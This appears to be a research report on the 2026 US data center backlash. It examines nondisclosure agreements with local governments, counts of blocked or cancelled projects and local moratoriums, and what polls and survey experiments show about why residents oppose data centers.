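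Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, says his company uses NDAs mainly because of securities law. Its shares are publicly traded, so news of a new campus could move the price, and an NDA keeps officials from unknowingly breaking insider-trading rules. This is a good argument for secrecy before an announcement, but it doesn't readily explain why the environmental study in Boyce was still secret a month after the state announced the project.

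Officials often argue that they would learn nothing without an NDA. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, says that NDAs let companies share more and let the state bring more people into the talks. A case in Pennsylvania gives the officials' argument some support. Craig High, a township supervisor there, refused to sign an NDA for Talen Energy, never met with the company, and found out months later that it was planning a data center.

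Refusing to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) doesn't always end the talks. Chaska, Minnesota, declined an NDA from CloudHQ, kept negotiating, and gave preliminary approval to a data center of 1.5 million square feet. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana is getting a $10 billion data center without NDAs, and has posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and final contract online. These cases show that large projects are possible without NDAs, but not how many developers walked away from towns that refused, because those towns may have no record of the projects they lost.

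TJ Ciccone of Oracle argues that the public process exposes all the information about a proposed data center, with or without an NDA. That may be true of many projects, but the city of Rosemount completed a rezoning without telling the public what it was for.

### Narrower secrecy

Much of the developers' case supports keeping a secret for only a few months, or keeping only certain facts secret. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition opposes a blanket ban on NDAs but has suggested limiting how long they last or which topics they cover. Braun would tell the public when a proposal is ready for elected officials to consider, but critics want to be told well before then.

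Pima County's NDAs now expire 90 days before any vote by a county body, and the county must then disclose all the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. By then a developer should have its land options and know whether the utility can serve the site. A listed company can comply with securities disclosure rules by announcing the project to everyone at once. The main disadvantage for the developer is that competitors learn of the plan up to three months earlier.

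Such a rule works only if it applies to the right vote. In Menomonie, the important early decision changed a definition, and residents might not have connected it with any project. If a 90-day rule had covered that change, the council could not have voted in April on a project for which it had signed an NDA in February.

Other proposals limit secrecy only on certain subjects. A bill in Georgia would ban only NDAs that hide electricity or water use. In *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Noël proposes also requiring disclosure of subsidies and the owner, and requiring a developer that builds without a known operator to name one as soon as possible. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, goes further and bars its officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

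### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 Microsoft became the first of the big technology companies to stop using NDAs with local governments. Google, Amazon and Meta declined to do the same when Ohio legislators asked them to in the spring. Amazon reversed its decision on October 2, a day after the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee asked it for copies of its agreements.

Amazon's promise to stop using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) covers government agencies and public utilities. When another developer starts a project, Amazon says it will try to keep that developer's NDA from limiting what Amazon or the government can say, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*. NDAs that officials have already signed stay in place. Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026)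 reports that one Amazon contractor had signed an NDA with an official in Wharton County, Texas, and that Amazon did not answer a question from Wired about its contractors.

OpenAI followed on November 5 with a pledge to drop nondisclosure agreements, with exceptions for security and trade secrets. The pledge applies to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026). As worded, it would not cover a new campus on the same terms as PORTS-Pike, which SB Energy will own and operate. OpenAI also promised to publish each site's water and electricity use, which may matter more to neighbors.

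Governments moved more slowly. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania banned the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs on data center projects. A member of his cabinet had signed one with Amazon. The ban doesn't cover the townships and counties that decide on zoning. The state House voted 171–31 for a bill that would deny a tax exemption to data centers without a pledge to avoid NDAs. In August the bill was waiting in the Senate.

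By August 21, legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against such NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed any data center transparency measure (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). A proposed ban failed in Minnesota's Senate on a 32–32 tie in 2025. One senator who opposes NDAs voted against it because it singled out one industry. Later Minnesota bills cover development projects in general (LexisNexis, *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*). Florida's new data center law, signed in May 2026, does not ban NDAs with state agencies (Florida Phoenix, *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*, 2026).

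The laws that did pass mostly concern resource use. New Jersey now requires operators to report their energy and water use to the state twice a year. California's governor signed seven laws in September, mainly on disclosure, environmental studies and protecting the grid, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. Most of these are probably not in force yet, because California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after signing. Cities there kept adopting moratoriums in October, but it was too early for the laws to have made a difference.

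| Measure | Latest reported status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's promise | In effect since March 2026 | Some NDAs of partners and contractors |
| Amazon's promise | In effect since October 2026 | Existing NDAs, and possibly contractors' |
| OpenAI's promise | Announced November 2026, for future sites | Sites that partners own or operate |
| Pennsylvania governor's ban | In effect | Townships and counties |
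| Pima County's 90-day rule | In effect | The period before the 90 days |
| New Jersey's S3379/A4096 | Signed August 2026 | NDAs |
| California's seven laws | Signed September 2026, most probably effective in January 2027 | Main focus is not NDAs |
| Delaware's transparency measure | Through the legislature by August 21 | Unclear |
| North Dakota's bill against agency NDAs | In committee on September 1 | Under an amendment, information that state law already protects |
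| Wisconsin's SB969 against data center NDAs | Died March 23, 2026 | Not applicable |

### Whether NDAs change the outcome

None of these inquiries compares how similar projects fared with and without an NDA. Bisnow calls NDAs "project killers", but supports this mainly with accounts from contentious meetings and from executives. One executive, David Tolson of DBT Data, says his company won support by being open in a community that had rejected five earlier projects whose developers would not name the user. He has an interest in presenting his company this way, and the story doesn't show how else the six projects differed.

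Of Wisconsin Watch's seven projects, one of the four with a local NDA was under construction in January 2026, compared with two of the three without. If Port Washington counts as having an NDA because of the state-level agreements, the figures become two of five and one of two. The comparison depends so heavily on how one project is classified that it is no evidence either way. In addition, Mount Pleasant, the other site under construction without an NDA, had wanted a large development since its deal with the manufacturer Foxconn largely fell through.

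Virginia would be no easier to study, since only six of its 31 localities had no known NDA. Changes in company policy offer a better comparison. Microsoft stopped using NDAs in March 2026, while Google and Meta were still defending them that spring. A researcher could compare how approval rates, delays and lawsuits changed from before March to after it for Microsoft's proposals and for Google's and Meta's. But Microsoft's new proposals need time to reach a final vote, and its other promises to communities in 2026 could also affect the results.

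## What counts of blocked projects and local bans show

Finding out whether secret or rented projects meet more opposition than others requires a list of proposals that includes the ones that went smoothly. The best-known public lists cover only projects that ran into trouble. They help show how much opposition there is and whether it is growing, but their totals are easy to misread.

### What the trackers count

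Data Center Watch, a research project of the firm 10a Labs, collects cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers the period to March 2025. The report classes a project as blocked if officials deny a permit or the developer withdraws because of local opposition. A project is delayed if its developer still wants approval but has fallen behind the original timetable, for example because of a lawsuit or a longer review.

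Heatmap Pro, a data service from the news site Heatmap, publishes a narrower count of projects canceled after local opposition and counts contested projects separately. In September 2025, Heatmap's *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* described the data on contested projects as preliminary and probably an undercount.

*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, which Gutierrez (2026) compiled for the consulting firm Carbon Direct, lists 46 projects that were canceled, withdrawn or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Each had to be at least 100 MW or explicitly meant for AI, and opposition had to be a main cause of its failure. In 20 cases the developer withdrew before a formal vote. Another 14 projects stalled, and only seven ended in a formal denial. In three cases the developer returned with a modified plan, and in three the local government rewrote its zoning to exclude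 data centers. (These add up to 47, so one project may appear twice.) A count based only on official votes would miss most of these defeats.

The trackers are not independent. Gutierrez used Data Center Watch to find cases. Both Gutierrez and Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) repeat Heatmap's yearly totals, so the 25 cancellations that all three publications give for 2025 come from a single count.

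### Data Center Watch's totals

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 6 blocked, others delayed | $64 billion | 142 |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

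The totals for early 2026 and the rise from 396 to 833 groups come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The 2025 totals come from Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) covers the latest quarter. Its headline says all 45 projects were blocked, but the article says "blocked or delayed".

Opponents stopped or slowed more projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the average announced value per project fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion. In the second quarter, the number of projects fell by 40 percent, while the number of opposition groups barely changed. The 45 projects affected then were still close to the total for all of 2025, so the second quarter looks more like a pause in growth than a return to earlier levels.

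Data Center Watch counts informal groups of neighbors who organize online, professional organizations with lawyers, and groups that oppose a related power plant. Its first report examined only 28 states, so part of the later increase may come from a wider search. Petition signatures suggest that much of the increase is real. The first report found about 31,000 signatures since 2022, while petitions collected more than 235,000 in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

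### Heatmap's cancellations

Heatmap Pro counted two canceled data center projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, including 21 in the second half of 2025. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Fortune reports more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026.

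The two trackers' figures for 2025 peak at different times. The second quarter accounts for 63 percent of the project value Data Center Watch recorded for the year, whereas most of the cancellations Heatmap counted came later. A few very expensive delayed projects can produce this difference, because Data Center Watch includes them in its total even though they may be cancelled much later or not at all.

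Data center cancellations in 2026 had reached at least $260 billion by the end of September, about half of it in the third quarter, according to Heatmap Pro figures in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). That leaves about $130 billion for the first half of the year, compared with the $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed. These figures are at least compatible, since Data Center Watch's total includes delays and should be higher.

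*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that $64 billion of investment was halted in the third quarter, half of Heatmap's figure. Both sources report a sharp rise in cancellations, but the twofold difference is a good reason not to rely on either dollar total.

### Local bans and state pauses

More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoriums, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (October 2026). The number appears to be cumulative, so it may include measures that have since expired. Prince George's County, Maryland, for example, paused its permits in September 2025, and a cumulative count would include it even if the pause has ended.

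Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several local measures from that summer, which differ greatly in strength:

| Place | Date | Measure | Data center proposal there at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | June 16 | One-year moratorium | Google's was in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 30 | 18-month moratorium | The briefing describes the measure as preemptive |
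| Harpersville, Alabama | August 3 | Six-month moratorium | No, but developers had approached neighboring communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | August 10 | Moratorium through 2031 | No specific proposal |
| Jefferson, Texas | August 10 | Resolution opposing data centers | The resolution followed the governor's audit order |

Harpersville's moratorium expires in February 2027 unless the town renews it, while the one in Arkansas lasts about five years. Jefferson's resolution declares opposition but doesn't seem to stop anyone from applying. Counting each as one restriction hides these differences. California cities adopted further moratoriums in the autumn.

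Most proposals for statewide moratoriums have failed or are still pending. Data Center Watch counted such proposals in 14 states in early 2026. Maine's came within one House vote of success, and the governor vetoed the bill in April. Oklahoma's also failed, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). In the 2026 election cycle, 17 ballot measures related to data centers advanced and another ten did not.

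New York went further, and by mid-June its legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state permits for any data center that draws 50 MW or more. Jefferson Public Radio calls it the first statewide moratorium of its kind. The order doesn't cover smaller sites, and since Anthropic has considered sites of about 50 MW, some developers might design theirs to stay below the threshold.

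Moratoriums matter less in places where nobody wanted to build. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, note that at least four Indiana counties had adopted moratoriums by April and none of them had a data center. Maine had less than 5 MW planned. Several of the governments in Data Center Watch's own examples also acted before anyone had applied.

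But the article appeared in June, before New York's order and the Texas audit. Texas has one of the largest concentrations of planned data centers in the country, so official pauses no longer affect only unimportant areas. A preemptive ban can also redirect projects that nobody has announced yet. Superior adopted its moratorium because of a data center across the state line, and the moratorium limits where the next one can be built.

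### Delays, dollars and causes

Some projects that Data Center Watch lists as delayed had already won important votes. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion data center by three votes to two in October 2024, and Fort Worth's city council approved the zoning for another in September 2024. Both remained on the list in March 2025 because they needed further approvals or infrastructure and opponents were still active. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune. An early defeat may therefore delay a developer very little.

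A tracker may also count a project as delayed in one period and blocked in another, so adding the periods together can count it twice. The $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, made up more than half the value of delayed projects in Data Center Watch's first report. By June 2026 Compass, one of its two developers, had withdrawn.

The dollar values are also incomplete. Only about 60 percent of projects have a disclosed figure for planned investment, and the share is lower among early proposals, which are the most likely to fail. So Heatmap's $260 billion is probably too low as a total of announced plans. If the projects without figures were as large on average as the others, the total would be about $430 billion, though they may well be smaller.

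Developers also include different things in the price. The $3 billion Powhatan project would have cost $10 million per megawatt, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 with its chips, so the price presumably covers little or none of the computing equipment. For Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia, Gutierrez could find only the $39 million paid for the land. A sum of such figures mixes complete data centers with buildings and bare plots.

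Most of this money had also not been spent. Random Lengths News mentions the cancellations alongside the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest in 2026. Subtracting the canceled amount from that total would be a mistake, because many canceled projects belonged to other developers, who might not have found a tenant or a loan, and the spending would have been spread over several years.

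The causes of delays and withdrawals are even harder to establish. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays only on opposition oversimplifies, since utilities, regulation and the market matter too. Near Raleigh, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew a 250 MW proposal after protests and petitions, but attributed the decision to changes in the zoning ordinance. Residents may have influenced those changes, or the developer may have wanted to withdraw anyway.

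The largest blocked project in the first report, for example, was Tract's $14 billion plan in Arizona. Data Center Watch writes that Tract withdrew the plan after residents pressed local authorities not to rezone the land. Gutierrez also describes local opposition, but does not make residents the main cause of the withdrawal. In that account, the plan never reached a public hearing and drew almost no public testimony. Professional planners in two neighboring cities wrote letters against it, although activists were also beginning to organize.

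Tract also announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport a few months later, after winning the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so it still counts the original as blocked. The original plan accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion that the report lists as blocked. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a $500 million project, then proposed a smaller building on the same site, farther from homes. Residents near Tract's original site did keep the project out, but for most of the blocked value in the report, opposition seems to have moved or changed a project without ending it.

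### The case that the delays are overstated

In spring 2026 many news sites reported that half of the US data center capacity planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. The figures came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled* names shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries as a major cause, so the claim was not mainly about public opposition.

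Knuhtsen and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, think the claim is wrong. They estimate that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) add in *Meta Compute* that two of Meta's campuses accounted for 2.5 GW. If these figures are right, Sightline missed a lot of construction.

They also argue that many of the delayed projects never had a realistic date. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work there. Another Texas developer, Cloudburst, planned to open only 50 MW of its 1.2 GW site in 2026, but some estimates counted the full 1.2 GW for that year. SemiAnalysis had left such projects out of its near-term forecast. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that North American hyperscalers would have built for themselves by the end of 2026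 changed by only about 1 percent, and its forecast for colocation by less than 5 percent.

They think opposition often stops speculative rezoning proposals but rarely slows a financed project that is already under way. They give one large exception, the planned Oracle campus in New Mexico, where they expect power to arrive only in 2029. State regulators postponed their reviews of the campus's air permits and ordered a public hearing, citing more than 7,000 public comments and the applicant's plan to amend its filings. The state also refused a route for the campus's gas pipeline across state land, and missing paperwork on historic preservation delayed the pipeline too.

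The evidence for these estimates is detailed but mostly private. SemiAnalysis combines satellite images, social media posts and site visits with records from thousands of local, state and utility websites. It sells the resulting model to technology companies and investors, and does not publish the full method. The article also promotes the model, so SemiAnalysis has an interest in making rival estimates look careless. Readers can easily check some of the article's examples, but not the forecast revisions.

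Even if the forecast is accurate, it can't show how much today's opposition will reduce capacity. SemiAnalysis itself says a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so most of what will open in 2026 got its land and permits before the protests grew. If a county refuses a rezoning now, the lost capacity would show up in 2028 or later. The forecast is good evidence that opposition has not yet seriously reduced the supply of computing power, but it is little evidence about the end of the decade.

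### Why the denominator matters

Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects blocked or delayed by opponents is hard to interpret without the total number of proposals. The 75 would be 5 percent of the total if developers had 1,500 proposals open in early 2026, and 15 percent if they had 500. A company might accept a 5 percent risk as an ordinary part of building, but spend heavily on consultation or secrecy to avoid a 15 percent risk.

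If developers propose twice as many projects, the number of cancellations will probably double even if people are no more hostile than before. Heatmap found that opposition tends to appear where companies propose and build the most. Cancellations roughly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, but if proposals had doubled over the same period, each project's risk of cancellation would only have roughly doubled.

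Measuring by power doesn't solve this. The 4.7 GW canceled in 2025 is 39 percent of the 12 GW that Sightline expected to open in 2026, or 1 percent of the power requested in the Texas queue. The first figure compares early plans with nearly finished buildings, and the second compares them with a queue full of duplicate requests. A better denominator would be all the proposals that came up for a local decision in 2025.

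Trackers publish percentages only for contested projects. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* reports that opponents had blocked or delayed 66 percent of the projects that faced protests. The update mentions 30 targeted projects, so its percentage is consistent with the 20 blocked or delayed projects in S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* gives 25 cancellations in 2025, about a quarter of the nearly 100 projects that faced opposition that year. In 2026 the share was about half.

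Opponents may have become more effective, or Heatmap may have changed its definition of a contested project. Either way, these percentages exclude projects that nobody fought, so secrecy could be working very well even if a high share of contested projects are cancelled.

### Whether the trackers record hosts, staging or secrecy

Data Center Watch classifies projects by outcome in its published definitions. These definitions don't distinguish projects by whether the AI developer would own or rent the site, how much land and power the site developer had already secured, or whether officials had signed NDAs. Heatmap's published totals don't separate projects in these ways either. But Data Center Watch sells data on individual projects, and its first report names their developers, so a researcher could look up these details case by case.

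SemiAnalysis comes closest to a comparison by host type, because it forecasts hyperscalers' own buildings and colocation separately. The upper limit on its revision is larger for colocation, but this does not establish that hosted projects are delayed more often, because "less than 5 percent" could also be 1 percent. The revisions also include late equipment and bad weather as well as opposition.

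Knuhtsen and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a project leaves its riskiest phase once the developer has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and approved permits. This supports the idea that early commitments lock a project in, but the researchers publish no failure rates for projects with and without those commitments. Developers who can secure land and power early may also be more experienced and better at dealing with residents.

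Gutierrez provides the most evidence on secrecy. He coded nearly 500 documents from seven of the 46 cases, using a large language model to help classify passages. Lack of transparency was among the main complaints in all seven. Across the wider list, this complaint was most prominent where a hyperscaler planned to be a tenant and worked through shell companies, as we would expect if hiding the user creates opponents.

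However, the list contains no projects that went ahead without trouble, and Gutierrez makes no causal claims. Secrecy is so common that it would turn up in many failed projects even if it had no effect. In Virginia, which has 11 of the 46 cases, most localities with existing or proposed data centers had signed NDAs. Residents may have complained about secrecy just as much where data centers were approved.

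Complaints about secrecy also don't prove that there was any. Gutierrez's summary of a rejected project in Monroe County, Georgia, lists an NDA among the main objections. But the NDA concerned a different project, from Google, and the county had publicly refused it. A test of whether secrecy causes opposition would have to record signed agreements separately from what residents believed.

Such a test could start with every application above a certain size in a few states, including the approved ones. For each, a researcher would record who owned the site, who would use it, what the developer had secured beforehand, and when residents learned each fact, then follow the project for at least a year after the user's name became public. This would still miss sites that developers gave up before applying. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that hyperscalers often drop sites without publicly cancelling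 them, and secret projects are probably the easiest to drop unnoticed.

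## What polls, survey experiments and online comments show

Trackers record only organized opposition. Polls also reach people who have never been to a zoning meeting, including those who like data centers and those who have never heard of them. The polls are very strong evidence that Americans turned against local data centers during 2026, but much weaker evidence of why. Pollsters have hardly ever asked whether people's opinions depend on who owns a site, who rents it or when the neighbors found out about it.

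### How opinion changed during 2026

Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 US adults between January 20 and 26 for *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). It asked whether data centers were mostly good, mostly bad or neither for five things. Pew asked 10,548 adults the same questions between July 20 and August 9 for *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026).

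| Share answering "mostly bad" for | All adults, January | All adults, August | Those who had heard of data centers, January | Those who had heard of data centers, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 51% | 57% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 40% | 56% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 20% | 27% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 16% | 24% |

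In January, a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centers, compared with 12 percent in August. Pew includes these people in its totals, so its figures rose partly because more people had heard of data centers. The last two columns, recalculated from Pew's numbers, exclude people who had heard nothing. This reduces the increase for energy costs from 12 points to 6, but the increase for quality of life only from 19 to 16.

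People who have heard more about data centers tend to like them less. In January, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. Many people have heard a lot because there is a dispute near them, so the pattern doesn't show that information alone makes people hostile or that companies should keep quiet.

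In two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). The second survey covered 1,320 citizens. In Virginia, 69 percent of voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that Virginians now find data centers almost as undesirable as nuclear power plants, which 33 percent of voters nationwide were comfortable with in 2023.

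By the November midterms, data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans were opposed too, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community and 23 percent called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Television networks often share exit-poll interviews, so the two results may not be independent.

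Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that restricted data centers or related equipment, survey researchers reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Votes are better evidence of public opinion than poll answers, although campaigners choose where to put a measure on the ballot.

An Economist/YouGov poll released on October 12 suggests that voting plans shifted more toward Democrats among people living close to data centers. Among those within about a mile of one, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 percent after May, compared with 53 to 55 percent nationwide, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). This is weak evidence because the group is probably small and some people may have learned only over the summer that they lived near a data center.

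### How wording changes the answer

In November 2025, researchers at Harvard and MIT had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about a data center in their area. About 40 percent supported it and 32 percent opposed it, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*. In early December, YouGov asked 2,247 registered voters a similar question for Caltech, and over 60 percent were opposed. Much of the difference is probably due to a text that the Caltech respondents read first, which Clark and Halsey (2026) give in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*. It described a "hyperscale" data center for training AI and stated that a Microsoft site in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month.

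The Caltech survey also included a small experiment. A random third of the respondents read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. These comparisons made little difference, but with about 750 people per version, the researchers could easily have missed an effect of four or five points. Since everyone read the basic figures, the experiment also can't show how much those figures raised opposition.

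It also matters whether a poll offers a neutral answer. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether they favored or opposed a data center in their area "to support artificial intelligence". It offered no middle option, and 71 percent were opposed. Annenberg's 49 percent dates from about the same time, but its respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers, and about 30 percent chose that answer.

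People are less supportive of data centers when they would be built nearby. In April, Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) found that registered voters supported building data centers in the United States by 43 to 34 percent, but opposed them in their own community by 44 to 35. The firm did this poll for America Is All In, which wants data centers to run on clean energy. Plautz and Marshall's *What do people know about data centers?* (2026) reports a January POLITICO poll of 2,093 adults in which half supported building more data centers across the country, but only 37 percent supported one within three miles of their home.

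The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that 65 percent opposed a local data center for AI by June. The institute says support fell from a little under half to about 20 percent in six months. Much of this fall probably comes from comparing answers to different questions, because Annenberg had already found only 21 percent in support by March.

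| Poll | When | What people judged | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard–MIT, in Axios | November 2025 | A data center in their area | 40% | 32% |
| Caltech, in Clark and Halsey | December 2025 | A hyperscale data center, after reading about water and electricity | Under 15% | Over 60% |
| POLITICO, in Plautz and Marshall | January 2026 | A data center within three miles | 37% | 28% |
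| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | New data centers in their area, with a middle option | 21% | 49% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | A data center for AI in their area, without a middle option | 27% | 71% |
| Global Strategy Group | April 2026 | Data centers in their community | 35% | 44% |
| UVA National Security Institute | By June 2026 | A data center for AI in their local area, with a "no opinion" option | Under 20% | 65% |
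| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | The same as in February–March | 14% | 61% |

Annenberg and Pew repeated their own questions, so their surveys are the best evidence of how much opinion changed. A trend line through this table would be misleading. The exit polls cover only voters, so they can't simply extend Annenberg's series.

### What people object to

Electricity prices probably explain only part of people's support for data centers. In the Harvard–MIT survey, people who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. But the difference fell by about half when the researchers accounted for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that quality of life was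 nearly three times as important as anything else the researchers measured, while Axios reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices.

I'm cautious about both numbers. "Quality of life" can mean noise, traffic, pollution or jobs. Someone who dislikes data centers for any reason will probably expect one to make life worse, so the answer may partly restate their opposition without explaining it.

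Open questions let people give their reasons in their own words. In August 2026, researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views and reported the results in Talking Points Memo. Environmental harm came up in 28 percent of answers, quality of life in 15 percent, distrust of AI and its industry in 13 percent and utility costs in 10 percent. Opponents in the University of Virginia survey most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

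Secrecy is not among the leading answers in either survey. This is only weak evidence against the idea that secrecy drives opposition nationally, because most respondents have no nearby project that anyone could have hidden from them. About 60 percent of Global Strategy Group's respondents were hearing at least something about data centers in the country, but only 35 percent were hearing about any in their own community. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) found the same gap in awareness, and also found that voters expect companies to build data centers whatever the community thinks.

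People who already lived near data centers were not especially hostile to them early in the year. In POLITICO's January poll, 53 percent of those within a mile of one would support another, compared with 31 percent of those at least 20 miles away. Global Strategy Group found that voters in counties with existing data centers resembled the general population. Rural voters in counties with a contested project were much more negative, with 34 percent viewing data centers favorably and 46 percent unfavorably. The disputes may have turned these voters against data centers, or may have started where people were already hostile.

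### Whether people object to AI or to the building

Who rents the chips should matter little to people who mainly object to noise, water use and turbines. But if people object to the AI industry, Anthropic may be right to worry that its name attracts opponents.

The polling firm Public First thinks opposition reflects concern about AI in general. Its August survey is the basis of ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*. Seb Wride, the firm's head of research, argues in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) that data centers have become the front line of an "otherwise intangible argument" about how fast to move on AI. The CBS exit poll fits this view, because voters who expect AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expect it to help were more open to them.

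In an experiment, University of Virginia researchers compared opposition to data centers with opposition to warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Data centers met more opposition than even nuclear plants. In *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, Cole (2026) attributes this to distrust of developers, big technology companies and the federal government, and to the belief that data centers bring few local benefits. The experiment shows the greater opposition more clearly than the reasons for it, because the facilities differ in many ways besides the companies behind them.

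Annenberg's results suggest the opposite. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42 percent, then 39 percent). Heavy AI users were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent) as people who never used AI (64 percent). Clark and Halsey found more support among AI users in December, so the pattern may have changed, or the surveys may have measured use differently.

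Both views could be right. Many people may have distrusted AI for years but had no way to act on their distrust until a company proposed a data center nearby. That distrust would then help explain who opposes data centers, and the spread of local projects would explain why opposition rose in 2026.

Global Strategy Group also asked whom people trusted to look out for them when companies build data centers. AI companies scored −27 points (trust minus distrust), and technology companies and utilities both scored −18, so a host that is a technology company might not be much more welcome than an AI developer. Local elected officials scored +11, but those who sign NDAs agree to withhold information from residents.

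Poll answers about data centers can change considerably when the question names a politician. In POLITICO's poll, 49 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris backed building more data centers, but only 28 percent did when the question described President Trump's push to develop AI by building them. The second question added both Trump and AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

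### A German experiment on who operates the data center

Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, come closer to testing whether a company's identity matters. They ran two kinds of experiment in Germany. One was a vignette experiment, which gives randomly chosen people different versions of a text and compares their answers. Drawing attention to digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own computing and data, increased support for building more data centers only marginally.

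In a conjoint experiment, people judge invented projects whose features a computer picks at random. One project might have a German operator, run on wind power and raise electricity prices a little, while the next might have an American operator, run on gas and leave prices unchanged. Each person usually judges several projects, so researchers can test many features at once.

Researchers measure the effect of one feature by averaging over all the others. In an invented example, people accept 55 percent of the projects with a German operator and 40 percent of those with an American one. Both groups contain a similar mix of energy sources and prices, because a computer chose them at random. The 15-point difference is therefore the average effect of the operator's nationality across the projects in the experiment. The effect could be larger or smaller for a very expensive or highly polluting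 project.

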